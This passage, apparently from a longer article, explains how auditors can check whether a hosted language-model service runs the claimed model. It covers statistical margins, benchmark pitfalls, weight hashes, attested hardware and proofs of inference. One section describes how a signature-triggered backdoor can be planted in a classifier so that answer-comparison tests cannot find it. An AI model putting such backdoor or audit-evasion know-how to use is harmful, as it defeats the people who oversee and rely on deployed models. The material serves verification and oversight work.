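The tester has to judge what margin suits the model's use. A difference of two points may be harmless in a tool that suggests film titles but unacceptable in one that checks drug doses. The tester can also state the margin as a distance between distributions, which Gao and colleagues' statistic estimates. A distance shows how large a difference is, which a verdict of "different" does not. When Gao and colleagues applied the statistic to commercial services, some implementations were further from Meta's released weights than a different language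 model would have been.

### Agreement on 300 inputs

When two models agree on every input tried, the tester can put a limit on how often they differ. The chance that models with a disagreement rate of δ agree on all of n random inputs is, as before, (1 − δ)ⁿ. The largest δ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − δ)ⁿ = 0.05, so δ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this gives 0.99%, or approximately 3/n. Agreement on 300 random inputs therefore works as an equivalence test with a margin of 1%. Allowing one disagreement with the same margin and confidence requires 473 inputs, and allowing two requires 628.

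A rate just below 1% can still matter. On a service that answers a million requests a day, it means almost 10,000 different answers.

The inputs must also be a random sample of the ones that matter. If the auditor uses 300 inputs that the reference gets wrong, the bound applies only to inputs of that kind.

The calculation also assumes that an unchanged model would repeat its answers, which is usually false for long replies. Using decoding that always picks the most likely token, Cai and colleagues compared replies from local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with those from commercial services. Across 100 prompts, the replies never matched exactly. For a chatbot, the auditor needs very short answers or a test that compares distributions.

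A random sample is worse at detecting changes that affect only rare inputs. If 2% of a company's requests are medical, a random sample of 300 contains about six medical questions. Even if the answers agree on all six, the disagreement rate on medical questions could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. A change that affects one request in 100,000 has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in the sample. The auditor can sample medical questions separately, but has to know in advance which kinds of input to test.

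### Undetectable backdoors

A deliberate change to a model can be infeasible to detect by comparing answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that somebody can alter any classifier so that a tester who can query both versions can't feasibly find an input on which they differ.

Their construction uses digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered classifier checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature. If they do, it changes its answer. Otherwise, it runs the original classifier. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a model that decides on loans. A customer who knows how can get any loan approved by changing the last digits of the requested amount.

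Without the key, an auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the changed model answers differently, and the proof assumes that this is infeasible. The auditor could send 300 billion queries and still see perfect agreement. So no test that only compares answers can have useful power against every possible change.

The result has limits, because an auditor with access to the weights may find the added signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but they prove this only for two simple kinds of model. An auditor who kept the January weights could detect any later change by comparing the files.

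### Equal benchmark scores

A service can match the benchmark scores a developer published for a model without running that same model, although people often use these scores as an informal test of whether the model has changed. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly could disagree on as many as 40% of them if they get different questions wrong.

Quantized models usually score about the same as the originals. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Gemma-2-9B and its copy both scored 71.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored higher than the original, 33.2% against 29.6%. But the mathematics score of the smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, so equal mathematics scores for that model would have been some evidence against quantization.

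A change in score can mislead too. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that the model had become much worse at mathematics.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version mostly called them prime and the June version mostly called them composite. A test of only composite numbers would therefore have shown a large improvement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used a balanced set of numbers and reported a smaller drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

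The original result was good evidence that the model's behaviour had changed, but poor evidence about its ability. OpenAI had never presented the two as the same model, and Chauvin and colleagues note that they were explicitly different versions. Models can also behave differently and still get the same score. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always answers "prime" and one that always answers "composite" both score 50%, yet they disagree on every question.

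A score may also belong to another version of the model. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and cited its high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The version in second place was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

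Anyone who relied on the name would have credited the released model with the other version's score. A lineage test might not have revealed the difference, because both versions presumably came from the same base model and a good lineage test should match them. The relevant test would have been whether their answers followed the same distribution.

A provider that wants to hide a change can also undermine any behavioural test.

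### What cooperation adds

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes the model names on hosted services as claims, not cryptographic attestations. A cooperating provider can supply better evidence than a name. This cooperation matters most for closed models, because nobody outside the company has their weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), an outside statistical test of such a model can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones.

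The easiest evidence to get is a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string computed from the file. Changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. For a downloaded model, comparing the hash with the one the developer published is a nearly perfect test for changes. The test can be too strict, since saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

For a rented model, a published hash doesn't show which file the provider loaded. It also covers only the weights, so a correct hash doesn't rule out a modified system prompt or infrastructure bugs. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X received a version with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describe infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's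 answers for weeks that year before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

### Attested hardware

Attested hardware links the hash to the running service. The provider runs the model in a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures the software and weights loaded there, then signs the measurements with a key from the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones.

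Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100. Throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, with 64 requests at a time, and by 15.4% with a single request. A busy provider would mostly see the smaller slowdown.

The customer still has to trust the chip maker, its firmware and the secrecy of its keys. The customer also needs to know which measurements to expect. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify model hashes. The protection also works only on certain chips. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

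For open models, activation fingerprints don't require special hardware. The provider sends a compact record of the model's internal values, and the verifier runs the same text through the weights and compares the results with the record. One such method, TOPLOC, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and tolerates the small numerical differences between machines. But the verifier must have the weights and the full prompt, and Song points out that a customer of a closed model never has these.

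### Proofs of inference

With a proof of inference, the customer doesn't need to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without necessarily revealing them. It then sends a mathematical proof with each answer that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

Such proofs have become much faster to produce but still take far longer than the inference itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 4,096-token sequence through the much larger Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and a request of that length cost 6.4 cents. The proof was about 135 megabytes, and checking it took 19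 seconds on one processor core.

Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, so they suit open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, with proofs of about 18.8 megabytes. According to Song, FlashProve takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt.

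Sable and FlashProve both prove something about a modified model. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding differences between machines can change a token. Both systems use exact integer arithmetic instead, which alters the answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A valid proof can therefore show that a provider has served the same integer model since January, but that model is a quantized copy of the one the developer trained.

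Providers can reduce the overhead of proofs by proving only a small random share of requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes this on the grounds that cheating is profitable only if a provider does it often. The calculation is the same as for agreement on random inputs. If 5% of responses come from the wrong model, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Song samples parts of the computation within a response, which lets the provider keep ordinary floating-point arithmetic. But with the default settings, a provider could skip or alter just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Stricter thresholds require more samples and longer proving times. Like an equivalence test, a sampled proof has a margin that readers need to know.

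### What to put in a report of a match

A reader should be able to work out from the report which possibilities the match makes less likely. For that, the auditor should give:

- the exact versions compared, with weight hashes if they exist, the service, the dates and the settings;
- whether the test was for lineage or for change, and which modifications it ignores by design;
- the number of queries, how the auditor chose them, and the similarity score with its threshold;
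- the false positive rate, with the number of unrelated models behind it and how closely they resembled the reference;
- for a change test, its power against specific changes, such as 8-bit quantization, at the number of queries used;
- any upper limit on the disagreement rate, and the kind of input to which it applies;
- what the provider supplied, and whom the reader has to trust as a result.

The auditor in the opening example could write, with invented numbers: "On 5 June, the service gave the same answer as the January model on 97 of 100 selected questions. None of 60 unrelated models, 12 of them with the same architecture, matched it on more than 61 questions. The service is very probably running the January model or a modified copy of it. Eight-bit copies score as high as the original on this test, so the result doesn't show that the model is unchanged."

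If the auditor had also run a change test, they could add to the report: "On 300 questions drawn at random from the company's own requests, the one-word answers were identical. With 95% confidence, the service would answer fewer than 1% of such questions differently. The sample included six medical questions, too few to draw a conclusion about medical use."
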